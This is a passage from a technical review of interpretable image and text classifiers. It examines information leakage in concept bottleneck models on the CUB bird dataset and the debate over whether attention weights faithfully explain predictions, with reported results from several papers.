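They also used saliency maps to check which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept score. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg. This was true even of independently trained models, whose training does not reward leakage. They acknowledge that saliency maps may be poorly suited to concept models, so this evidence was only suggestive.

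Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez report in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training the class predictor on concept probabilities instead of true concepts makes it more accurate, but corrupts the concept predictions and makes them harder to correct by hand. They name an insufficient set of concepts as one cause.

### What CUB's labels can support

None of these experiments measured how much of the accuracy on CUB comes from the named attributes. Saralajew and colleagues try to measure this in their audit, starting with the labels.

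The majority-vote labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, match about 82% of the original answers for individual photographs. Agreement rises only to 84% when the audit keeps just the answers that annotators marked as definite. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the annotator saw an attribute that the species label marks as absent. This happens, for example, when males and females differ and the attribute belongs to the less common plumage. In the other conflicts, the annotator did not see an attribute that the species label marks as present, often because the bird's pose hides it. Some of the original answers are also wrong, since only one worker described each photograph.

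A model that described every photograph correctly would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. The ordinary concept bottleneck and the concept embedding model (CEM) in the audit score about 95%. They can reach that score only by giving typical answers for the species, including for parts of the bird that the photograph does not show. A network could match every concept label by recognising the species and looking up its list of attributes, without detecting any of those attributes in the photograph. Concept accuracy, which papers report as a measure of interpretability, partly measures how well the network recognises species.

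To test how well birds could be identified from the attributes in each photograph, the researchers then gave the original yes-or-no answers to three kinds of classifier. The best, a small neural network, identified the species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The reported accuracy of concept models on CUB is usually above 70%.

Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5% as the centre of a band, not a ceiling, because the answers contain errors and a yes or no leaves out shades that a network can detect, such as exactly how yellow a belly is. They take accuracy far above the band as a reason to find out where the extra accuracy comes from. The figure is consistent with the earlier calculation that the attributes could identify every species, because that calculation used the majority-vote labels, which work like a barcode for each species, while the 37.5% comes from what someone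 saw in each picture.

### What the scores contain

The audit next trained a linear classifier to predict species from the concept scores alone, once with the exact scores and once with the scores rounded to yes or no. The models themselves used a ResNet-18 backbone and full photographs.

| Model and training labels | The model's own accuracy | From exact scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
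| CEM, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Concept bottleneck, photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

For CEM, the gap between the first two columns comes from information that reaches the prediction through the vectors but not through the scores a user can see. A linear classifier on the vectors recovered most or all of that gap. The gap for the ordinary bottleneck is harder to interpret because its class predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while the audit's classifier was trained afterwards. That difference in training may alone explain part of the gap.

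The last column shows, more surprisingly, that rounding hardly matters with species labels, so differences like 0.81 against 0.83 add almost nothing to what a linear classifier can recover. The information is in the yes-or-no answers, because the network has learned to reproduce each species' fixed pattern of answers. With photograph labels, there is no such pattern to learn, and rounding lowers CEM's score by over 13 points. Rounding is therefore a weak defence on the usual version of CUB, where the rounded answers can still identify the species.

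### Shrinking what each score can see

If a network scores "red crown" by recognising the species from the whole bird, limiting it to small parts of the picture should remove much of the species information from the score. The audit used BagNet, a backbone in which each feature depends only on a small square of the picture. A square 33 pixels wide covers about 2% of a photograph 224 pixels wide.

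All models in this experiment have the same design apart from the backbone. For each concept, the model compares the features at every position with a learned vector and keeps the best match, much as a prototype network does. It is trained only on the majority-vote concept labels. The researchers then freeze it and fit a linear classifier to its scores. The final row of the table adds joint training on the species.

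| What each feature can see | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph (ResNet-50) | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Restricting the model's view from the whole photograph to squares of 33 pixels lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside the small region where a person would look. The results for smaller squares are weaker evidence for this, because nobody could judge the shape of a bill or the pattern of a wing from a 9-pixel square, so part of that drop comes from losing legitimate information.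 The audit notes this limitation, and also that changing the backbone may change more than its field of view, so it does not present the figures as an exact breakdown of where accuracy comes from.

Joint training gives the clearest result because the backbone stays the same. Species accuracy rises by 12 points while concept accuracy falls by 20, so the concept scores become more useful for identifying species even though they describe the bird's attributes less accurately. This is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability within a single design, at least if a concept score is supposed to describe its concept.

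Species information can also enter through the size of the scores. An ordinary concept score is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The angle measures how well the features match the concept, but in one such model the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing all lengths at 1 changed concept accuracy by about one point and cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Part of this drop may come from the narrow range of the new scores, which makes them harder to learn from.

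The audit describes the 33-pixel model's result of 43% as close to what the attributes themselves support, which is somewhat generous. The reference figure of 37.5% comes from photograph labels, and the same model reached only 25% when trained on those labels. The two results fall on either side of 37.5%, so they support a rough range but not a precise match.

### Looking in the wrong place

A small field of view limits where the evidence for a score can come from, but that evidence may still come from the wrong square of the image. Each BagNet feature belongs to a known square, so the audit could check whether the best match for a concept lay within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept.

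With species labels, the match was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, 21% of wing concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The network had mostly used the head to score the other parts. This makes sense, since every bird of a species has the same labels and the head is the best clue to the species. Photograph labels made the explanations more truthful but the model less accurate. With them, the match was in the right place for 59% of head concepts, 46% of body concepts, 39% of wing concepts and 8% of tail concepts.

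The researchers also blurred the body part that a concept names and measured how far the concept's score fell. If the score for a yellow wing depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower the score more than blurring a random area does. In the 33-pixel model, the score fell by 0.437, compared with about 0.08 for a random area, on a scale from −1 to 1. In CEM, it fell by 0.034, compared with 0.017, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet blurring the part changed CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, a change that a user could hardly have explained from the concept scores.

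Even the 33-pixel model reacted mainly to the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135.

This also matters when people correct concept scores. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species, and the class predictor has learned to use it that way, a birdwatcher who corrects the score after looking at the beak will change the model's evidence about the species in a way that has little to do with the beak. The audit did not test corrections, so how often this happens is unknown. The audit also covered only one dataset, and the two models in the blurring test used different backbones and differently cropped photographs, so each is best compared with its own random-area result. Saralajew and colleagues do not regard all the additional accuracy as a defect, but they want researchers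 to identify its source before crediting it to the concepts.

### Concept scores from vision-language models

The audit's better labels require someone to describe every photograph, which is expensive. Many recent concept models avoid labels by taking their scores from a vision-language model such as CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a phrase, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and phrase match. The concept score is found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. If a photograph becomes (0.6, 0.8) and "red crown" becomes (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. If "white belly" becomes (1, 0), its score is 0.6.

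Designers can therefore use any concept they can put into words, and a language model can generate thousands of them. These models are often called label-free. But the method includes no check that the score for "red crown" depends on whether a red crown is present.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested CLIP's concept scores against CUB's 312 original attributes. With the smaller of two CLIP versions, the scores distinguished photographs with an attribute from those without it with an AUC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing. A linear layer trained on attribute labels, using the same image features, reached 0.88. On SUN, a dataset of scenes with broader attributes, CLIP reached 0.75 and the trained layer 0.95. Yet species classifiers built on the two kinds of score were about equally accurate on CUB. The CLIP scores evidently contain plenty of information about the species but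 very little about the attributes they are named after. The result resembles the theorem in *VLG-CBM* that enough random concepts can replace the backbone's features.

### Clarity

To expose such cases, Panousis and Marcos combine three quantities into one measure, which they call Clarity. Accuracy is the share of correct class predictions. Sparsity is the share of concepts that the model leaves inactive for a given picture. Precision is the share of active concepts that are actually present according to the labels for that picture. Clarity is their harmonic mean,

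3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy),

which stays low if any one of the three is low.

The tested models learn which concepts to activate for each picture. The table shows two sources of concept scores and two methods of choosing concepts, all with the larger version of CLIP. One method penalises the number of active concepts, and the other learns a probability that each concept should be active. Each model's threshold for activating a concept is the one that gives the highest Clarity.

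| Concept scores on CUB | Method of choosing | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no attribute labels | Penalty on number | 83.2% | 83.7% | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP, no attribute labels | Learned probability | 76.4% | 95.6% | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Trained on attribute labels | Penalty on number | 80.0% | 84.3% | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| Trained on attribute labels | Learned probability | 77.5% | 96.6% | 53.8% | 0.72 |

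The most accurate model activates about 51 of the 312 attributes for a typical bird, and only about 8 of them are right. The model with the highest Clarity activates about 11, of which 6 are right. In the two photographs that the paper shows in detail, 28 and 30 attributes are present. If that is typical, attributes chosen at random would be right about 9% of the time, so the most accurate model's precision of 15% is not much better than chance. An ordinary average of the three quantities would separate the two models much less than Clarity does, at 0.61 and 0.76.

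Panousis and Marcos describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and interpretability. The first and last rows do show a trade-off, with 38 points more precision for 5.7 points less accuracy, but they differ both in the source of the scores and in whether they use the learned probability or the penalty on number. With the learned probability, changing only the source of the scores triples precision and slightly raises accuracy. With the penalty on number, the same change more than doubles precision and lowers accuracy by 3.2 points. Much of the poor precision therefore came from using CLIP scores without labels. Fixing it caused little or no loss of accuracy but required substantial annotation.

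Established label-free designs also did badly when given CUB's attributes in place of their own concept lists. A label-free concept bottleneck reached 70.1% accuracy with 16.9% precision, and a post-hoc one, which adds concepts to a trained black box, reached 55.5% accuracy with 10.9% precision. Panousis and Marcos point out that the developers intended these designs for much larger vocabularies, so this test may not suit them.

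Precision also has limits. It relies on the photograph labels that the audit found to be noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. Nor does it show whether an active concept depends on the right part of the bird. In these models, the layer that selects the active concepts takes the backbone's features as input and is trained on species labels, so its selection can carry information about the species. For example, a model could activate six correct attributes and still encode the species in its choice of those six.

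### The trust study

Panousis and Marcos tested whether Clarity matches people's impressions by showing 30 examples to each of 50 participants. Each example listed the active concepts for a picture, with numbers and colours showing how strongly each concept supported or opposed the prediction. Participants judged from this whether the prediction was right, on a five-point scale from "almost sure it's wrong" (−2) to "almost sure it's right" (+2). A model's trust score is the average of its ratings.

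Across models, trust correlated with Clarity at 0.975, with precision at 0.940 and with sparsity at 0.63. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.47, which is not statistically significant, and there was no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more.

The study measured how much people trusted the models, but not whether that trust was justified. Someone who answered "almost sure it's right" every time would give every model the highest possible trust score. Participants in HIVE believed more than half of the wrong predictions that came with explanations, so high trust is not obviously good. Panousis and Marcos had the data to check how often the ratings matched whether the model was right, which would have been a more useful result.

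The correlations also rest on very few models. The published significance levels are consistent with correlations calculated from about eight averages, one for each model, however many people gave ratings. With so few points, the difference between 0.975 for Clarity and 0.940 for precision is too small to establish that Clarity predicts trust better. Leaving sparsity out of the Clarity formula gave the same correlation of 0.975. The study does support the claim that people have more confidence in explanations whose concepts are correct.

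### The defence of leakage

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who was first author on the CEM paper, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model limited to such a list cannot be accurate. If people won't use inaccurate models, forbidding leakage makes concept models useless in practice.

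His main experiment keeps only 22 of CUB's 112 attributes. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, is 47.6% accurate. A hybrid model that adds 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 scores reaches 73.3%. He counts such a sidechannel as a form of leakage. The hybrid predicts the attributes about as well as the bottleneck does, and it becomes more accurate when someone corrects them.

He calls leakage benign if the additional information supplies whatever the concepts leave out about the class and stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. In the four-species example, the information about bill length that distinguishes A from B would have to be stored outside the score for "red crown". If the model instead distinguishes them by red-crown scores of 0.81 and 0.83, a birdwatcher who confirms the red crown sets both scores to 1 and erases the difference.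 This correct answer lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%. Similarly, on an animal dataset with only 9 of its 85 attributes used, jointly trained bottlenecks began with higher accuracy than independent ones but lost some of it as they received corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages benign leakage by adding a term to the training objective, the class loss computed with true concept labels in place of all the concept scores. The model must then predict the class well from correct concepts and whatever else it has stored. He suggests that the simplest way for a network to do this is to use the concepts it receives and store only the information they lack. An experiment with an ordinary black-box model gives this some support. He replaced 22 of the model's internal numbers with true attribute labels when computing the added term, but never trained the model to predict the attributes.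 The 22 numbers still came to predict them, with an average AUC of 0.81.

He also compared the weights that the models' linear layers give to their inputs. For a typical species, 4.3 of the hybrid's five largest weights were on attributes that also had one of the five largest weights in the bottleneck. Two bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. A hybrid trained without the additional term shared only 2.0 with the bottleneck. He concludes that if the bottleneck counts as interpretable, it is unclear why the hybrid should not.

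Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that when concepts are incomplete, some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections unless they are trained with the additional term. He also concedes that leaky models explain their predictions only partially. He accepts that leakage may make corrections less reliable when new data differ from the training data, and that it may help a model learn misleading shortcuts. He calls these concerns legitimate but regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general, and does not try to answer them.

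The comparison of weights provides limited reassurance, because even when five attributes have large weights, 500 small weights on unnamed numbers can together decide the prediction. This must happen often, since the hybrid is right on at least a quarter of the test photographs that the bottleneck gets wrong. Debot and Marra's independence score would measure this effect directly.

In the audit, Saralajew and colleagues cite the defence and agree that leakage can be benign. The two papers differ on whether leakage is needed on CUB, because the defence calls the full list of 112 attributes complete by construction and the audit calls it incomplete. Both are right about the labels they use, since the defence's majority-vote labels give every species a unique combination of attributes and the audit's photograph labels do not. Espinosa Zarlenga also complains that claims about leakage and interpretability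 are often too vague to refute. The blurring test, which CEM's scores failed, addresses this by specifying in advance how a concept score should change when its evidence disappears.

A model without leakage is wrong more often when concepts are missing, but its concepts still account for every prediction, including the wrong ones. He is therefore less convincing when he says that such a model would also explain its predictions only partially. In the hybrid, by contrast, a birdwatcher who reads "red crown, barred wing" cannot tell whether those attributes or the 500 unnamed numbers determined the prediction.

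## Attention-based classifiers and whether their weights explain

Attention does not require the attribute labels that concept models need, or the extra layer and several stages of training that prototype networks need. It usually makes a network more accurate. Its weights are easy to draw as a heat map, but they do not necessarily show what a prediction depends on, and most of the changes that made them more faithful lowered accuracy. Most of the careful tests used text classifiers, so much of the evidence below concerns text rather than images of birds.

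### A weighted average

An attention layer receives a list of numbers *h*ᵢ for each part of the input, such as a patch of a photograph or a word in a review. A small network gives each part a score *s*ᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ).

The layer then outputs the weighted average, Σ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. In the invented example below, each *h*ᵢ is a single number representing evidence that the bird is a woodpecker.

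| Part of the photograph | Score | Weight | Evidence | Weight × evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 0.665 | 3 | 1.995 |
| Wing | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Branch | 0 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |

The weighted average is 2.15, compared with 1 for an ordinary average of the three. Attention makes the evidence clearer by giving the branch little weight. The weights are available as soon as the network makes its prediction, and a heat map of them would show a bright head and a dark branch.

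In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) compared text classifiers that learn their attention weights with classifiers whose attention weights are all fixed to be equal. They scored both by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses true cases or raises false alarms. Learned weights raised F1 from 0.706 to 0.775 for recognising diabetes in hospital records and from 0.879 to 0.902 for judging film reviews. On three of the six tasks, the gain was less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter reasonably argued that weights a model hardly needs cannot explain much, and they dropped two of those three tasks from their later tests.

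### Finding cancer in tissue slides

Pathology offers a strong case for attention. A slide is too large for a network to process whole, and pathologists rarely have time to mark every diseased cell, so researchers cut the slide into patches and train on one label for the whole image. This is called multiple-instance learning. An image counts as positive if at least one patch is positive, but the label doesn't identify which patches are.

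In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) used attention to combine the patches. They compared this with models that use the same kind of network but combine patches differently, so the comparison is well matched. Some of these models average the patches' features or take the maximum of each feature. Others score each patch separately and combine the scores, which makes them easier to interpret. Ilse and colleagues also tried a "gated" version of attention, in which a second small network adjusts the attention scores.

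| Way of combining patches | Accuracy, breast cancer | Accuracy, colon cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Score each patch, take the maximum | 61.4% | 84.2% |
| Score each patch, take the average | 67.2% | 77.2% |
| Maximum of each feature | 60.7% | 82.4% |
| Average of the features | 74.1% | 86.0% |
| Attention | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| Gated attention | 75.5% | 89.8% |

On the colon slides, attention beat a plain average by 4.4 points. The breast cancer result was closer to a tie, because gated attention's lead of 1.4 points amounts to less than one image in a dataset of 58. On five older benchmarks, attention did about as well as the best earlier methods. Its advantage was largest on an artificial task with little training data, in which the network had to tell whether a set of handwritten digits contained a 9.

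Ilse and colleagues claim in their abstract that they achieve these results "without sacrificing interpretability". As support, they show a colon slide in which the heat map largely matches the epithelial cells that experts had marked. This comparison tests the heat map's plausibility but not its faithfulness, because they did not remove the highlighted patches to see whether the prediction changed.

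The map can also mislead because Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights so that the highest in each image becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. Even a healthy slide would have a patch at full brightness, since softmax weights must sum to 1 whether or not any patch shows disease. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that attention does not score individual patches as the simpler classifiers do, and call it a proxy for such scores.

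### What a weight leaves out

A weight measures how much of *h*ᵢ enters the average, but not what *h*ᵢ contains. In the woodpecker example, the head contributes 1.995 because its weight is high and its evidence is strong. If the head's evidence were 0.1 and the branch's were 20, the branch would contribute 1.8 and the head less than 0.1. The heat map could stay the same, because *h*ᵢ in a real network is a long list of numbers, and the numbers that determine the attention score need not be the ones that count as evidence.

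A deeper problem is that by the time a network computes attention, *h*ᵢ usually contains information from other parts of the input. Text classifiers often use an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. The *h*ᵢ for the last word can then summarise the whole sentence, and a high weight on a full stop may mean that the network is using that summary. Image networks also mix information across the input. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) found in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* that a patch's features in a vision transformer come to represent the class partly through attention to the rest of the picture. The "branch" in the example might therefore carry information about the head.

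Layers after the attention can further change how a patch's attention weight relates to its contribution. Suppose a later layer passes on only the amount by which its total input exceeds 1. Two patches that each contribute 0.6 to that input produce 0.2 together but nothing alone, so there is no single correct way to divide the 0.2 between them. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) likewise notes that patches with low attention can still contribute substantially in pathology models.

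Attention passes Di Marino and colleagues' test for strong interpretability because its weights help produce every output. It can still fail as an explanation for any of these reasons.

### Jain and Wallace's case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on bidirectional LSTMs, using tasks that included film reviews, hospital records and questions about news articles.

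For the first condition, they compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly. They used Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. A value of 0.4 means that, ignoring ties, the rankings agree on the order of 70% of all pairs of words. The average *τ* ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. Agreement was similarly low, from 0.05 to 0.44, when they compared the weights with how much the output changed after deleting each word.

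In a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients was much higher, ranging from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower in the LSTM because it mixes information across words, so a heat map assigns to one word a weight that the network gave to a summary of many. The comparison is also evidence against part of an objection they raise themselves, that unimportant words add noise to *τ*, since such noise should have lowered agreement in the simpler network too.

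To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but they found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then searched whole datasets for alternative weights, allowing the output to change by at most 0.01 in the classification tasks. For many texts, they found weights almost as different from the originals as possible.

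Positive diagnoses of diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights did change those predictions, probably because a few words in the record reveal the diagnosis. Attention may therefore explain a prediction well when the evidence is concentrated in a few places, which is also when a person could most easily find it without help.

### Removing what the network attended to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the *h*ᵢ by importance, regardless of which words the information in each *h*ᵢ came from. To test this, they set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

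The first networks tested read a text with an LSTM-like encoder and then attend to its sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. Some of these cases don't count against the weights as explanations, because a question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

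Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks items well by importance, the change should come early. It often came very late. In every model with an encoder, the texts where ranking by gradients changed the class sooner than ranking by attention outnumbered the texts where attention was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. When a network attends to hundreds of words, changing a decision could require removing far too many items for a person to consider.

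They then varied how much of the text each *h*ᵢ could draw on. Decisions changed after fewer removals when each *h*ᵢ depended only on nearby words, and after far fewer when it depended on its own word alone. In that last case, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients did, or better. An appendix lists the accuracy of each version. The figures below are for the models that attend directly to words, and are low partly because the tasks have five or ten classes.

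| Dataset | Whole text | Near neighbours | Single word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 75.5% | 73.1% | 72.3% |
| IMDB | 49.1% | 48.2% | 45.4% |
| Amazon | 56.6% | 54.4% | 50.2% |
| Yelp | 62.3% | 60.7% | 58.2% |

Stopping the mixing made the attention weights better explanations but lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 6.4 points. This is a trade-off, although Serrano and Smith do not present it as one. Some of the earlier changes of class happened because these models were more fragile, since removing words at random also changed their decisions sooner. That fragility does not explain why attention caught up with gradients.

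The loss in accuracy depends on the task. Jain and Wallace report that their simpler networks did about as well as LSTMs at classification but markedly worse at answering questions. For example, to answer where Sandra is in a short story, a network has to connect her name with a place mentioned later, which it cannot do by processing each word separately.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the low correlations but dispute the experiments with alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parts trained jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace bypassed those parts and chose new weights separately for each text. The average IMDb review has 179 words, which leaves much freedom to find weights that produce the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

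They say a fairer test is to train a complete second network, called an adversary, to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded on all four tasks they kept, though the weights could not differ as freely as in Jain and Wallace's version. They concluded that the results partly support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but that the earlier experiments had exaggerated how easy it is. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later found that the method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The problem may be largely confined to classification, which is the kind of task most inherently interpretable models perform.

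In their most original test, they checked whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They gave the weights to a simple model that processes each word separately and measured its F1.

| Weights used by the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
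| From the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights were the best or nearly the best on every task, so they are not arbitrary. They pick out words that help predict the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the adversary's poor results on three tasks as evidence that its weights are not equally good alternatives.

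The same results can also be evidence against treating attention as an explanation. On the IMDb reviews, an adversary trained with the same setting had an F1 of 0.905, slightly better than the original network's 0.902, yet the simple model did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. A network can therefore be just as accurate while its heat map highlights the wrong words, because the information it needs has spread to whichever words it attends to. Ordinary training did not produce such a network here, but if it had, the network's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The test also measures whether a word is informative about the answer, not whether the LSTM relied on it.

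### Two meanings of explanation

The two sides disagree more about what an explanation has to do than about the facts. Jain and Wallace want it to be faithful and exclusive, so that an equally good but incompatible explanation counts against it. They concede that a text may contain several sufficient reasons, but think a model should then highlight all of them. Serrano and Smith also require faithfulness, but only to the numbers that enter the attention layer.

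Wiegreffe and Pinter allow for a second meaning of "explanation", in which it only has to be plausible. By that standard, other heat maps can exist without undermining an explanation, and only people can judge whether it is plausible. They agree that anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention should hesitate.

Attention-based classifiers support the claim that inherently interpretable models avoid the trade-off only if their attention weights explain how the model reached its decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply shows that the weights carry information, but does not establish that they explain the decision in this sense.

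Even plausible explanations from attention weights may not help people much. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where the weights agree well with other measures of importance, which should favour attention as an explanation. They still found, in experiments with people, that attention maps did not increase trust in the model or reliance on it.

### Training the hidden states to differ

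In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) traced part of the problem to the *h*ᵢ being too similar. In the woodpecker example, swapping the weights of the head and the branch changes the total from 2.15 to −0.15. If the three parts instead had evidence of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, the same swap would change it only from 2.02 to 1.96. The weights would then hardly affect the prediction, so a heat map of them would do little to explain it.

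They measured this similarity as conicity, the average cosine similarity between each *h*ᵢ and the mean of them all. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs, much higher than for lists pointing in random directions. Their "diversity" model adds a penalty to the training objective,

classification loss + *λ* × conicity,

which pushes the *h*ᵢ apart. It reduced conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24. The table shows six of their datasets. The last two columns give the correlation between attention weights and gradients.

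| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diversity | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.60% | 95.40% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.73% | 92.90% | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 81.79% | 79.95% | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Anaemia | 88.54% | 90.09% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 78.23% | 76.96% | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.07% | 58.19% | 0.58 | 0.75 |

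The weights became more faithful on several tests. The correlation rose on every dataset except SNLI. In many datasets, removing the most attended items changed decisions much sooner than before, and shuffling the weights changed the output considerably. The shuffling result is weaker evidence than the removal result, because the penalty makes the *h*ᵢ differ, which almost guarantees that shuffling will change the output.

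The heat maps also became more plausible. On the Yelp reviews, ordinary LSTMs placed 28.6% of their attention on punctuation, which made up 11% of the text, while the new model placed 3.1% there. Fifteen computer science graduates compared the two models' heat maps on four datasets and preferred the new model's in 62% to 99% of cases.

Mohankumar and colleagues call the accuracy comparable. It fell on nine of the 14 datasets in their results and by about half a point on average, with the largest loss, 4.9 points, on the CNN questions. It rose on the other five, though by 0.1 points or less on two of them, and the correlation with gradients also rose on all five. The paper gives no margin of error for accuracy, so it is unclear how many of these joint gains would recur if the models were trained again.

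A simpler model, which processes each word without context from the others and then applies attention, sometimes did just as well. It scored 80.05% on the short film reviews, slightly more than the diversity model. But it scored only 42% on the easiest question-answering task, where the diversity model got every answer right. Diversity training seems most worthwhile where a model needs context, since it recovers some faithfulness while keeping that context.

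### Adding up contributions by region

Another remedy is to show how much each part contributes to the prediction instead of showing its weight. In pathology, Additive MIL, introduced by Javed and colleagues in 2022, computes the prediction as an exact sum of contributions from regions of the slide. In the woodpecker example, the map would show 1.995, 0.245 and −0.090, so a user could see that the branch counted against the answer. Networks with one linear layer after the attention, like those of Ilse and colleagues, already allow this calculation on the score before it is converted to a probability, but their maps show the weights.

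Even when regions' contributions add up exactly to the total, a region's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. If someone covers the head, softmax redistributes its weight to the wing and the branch, whose weights become 0.731 and 0.269. The total falls by 1.69, to 0.46, rather than by the head's contribution of 1.995. The restriction to a sum also limits how later layers can combine regions, which could reduce accuracy when a diagnosis depends on several regions together.

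*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* objects that Additive MIL only gives users another heat map, which shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Another design, SI-MIL, uses measurements of cell nuclei that pathologists can understand, but these come from a separate network and are affected by its errors. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, also reject attention maps as unfaithful. Their model finds recurring visual concepts in the patches and uses them to classify slides. They report accuracy comparable to that of the best existing models on two datasets, so they do not claim to improve both accuracy and interpretability.

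Two image classifiers build related ideas into transformers. The Concept Transformer (2022) attends to a list of concepts and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the attention they receive, so each concept's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly. INTR (2024) gives each class its own query (the list of numbers used to compute attention scores), and therefore its own heat map. Both designs make it clearer how attention leads to a class. But their backbones mix information between patches first, so neither design by itself guarantees that the information came from the highlighted patch. Covering that patch in the photograph and rerunning the whole network would test this directly.

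### Heat maps from vision transformers

Vision transformers contain many attention layers, so they have no single set of weights to visualize. A common solution, attention rollout, averages the weights within each layer and multiplies them across layers. For example, if patch A gives patch B a weight of 0.6, and B gave patch C a weight of 0.5 in the previous layer, then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 flows from C to A along that path.

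In *Exploring Vision Transformers for Fine-grained Classification*, Conde (2021) makes the typical claim that his model improves both accuracy and interpretability. The model uses attention to find the informative parts of a picture, and he tests it on CUB and three other datasets. He writes that he proves its interpretability "via qualitative results", meaning example pictures. Readers can check the model's accuracy against other models, but example pictures cannot establish that the highlighted regions determined the answer.

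CUB makes attention maps look better than they should, because each photograph is labelled with one bird and any map that highlights it seems right. Rollout also gives the same map for every class, as *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) points out. The map might show that the network attended to the head, but not why it classified the bird as one woodpecker rather than another. That study therefore also uses a version that combines attention with gradients to produce a separate map for each class.

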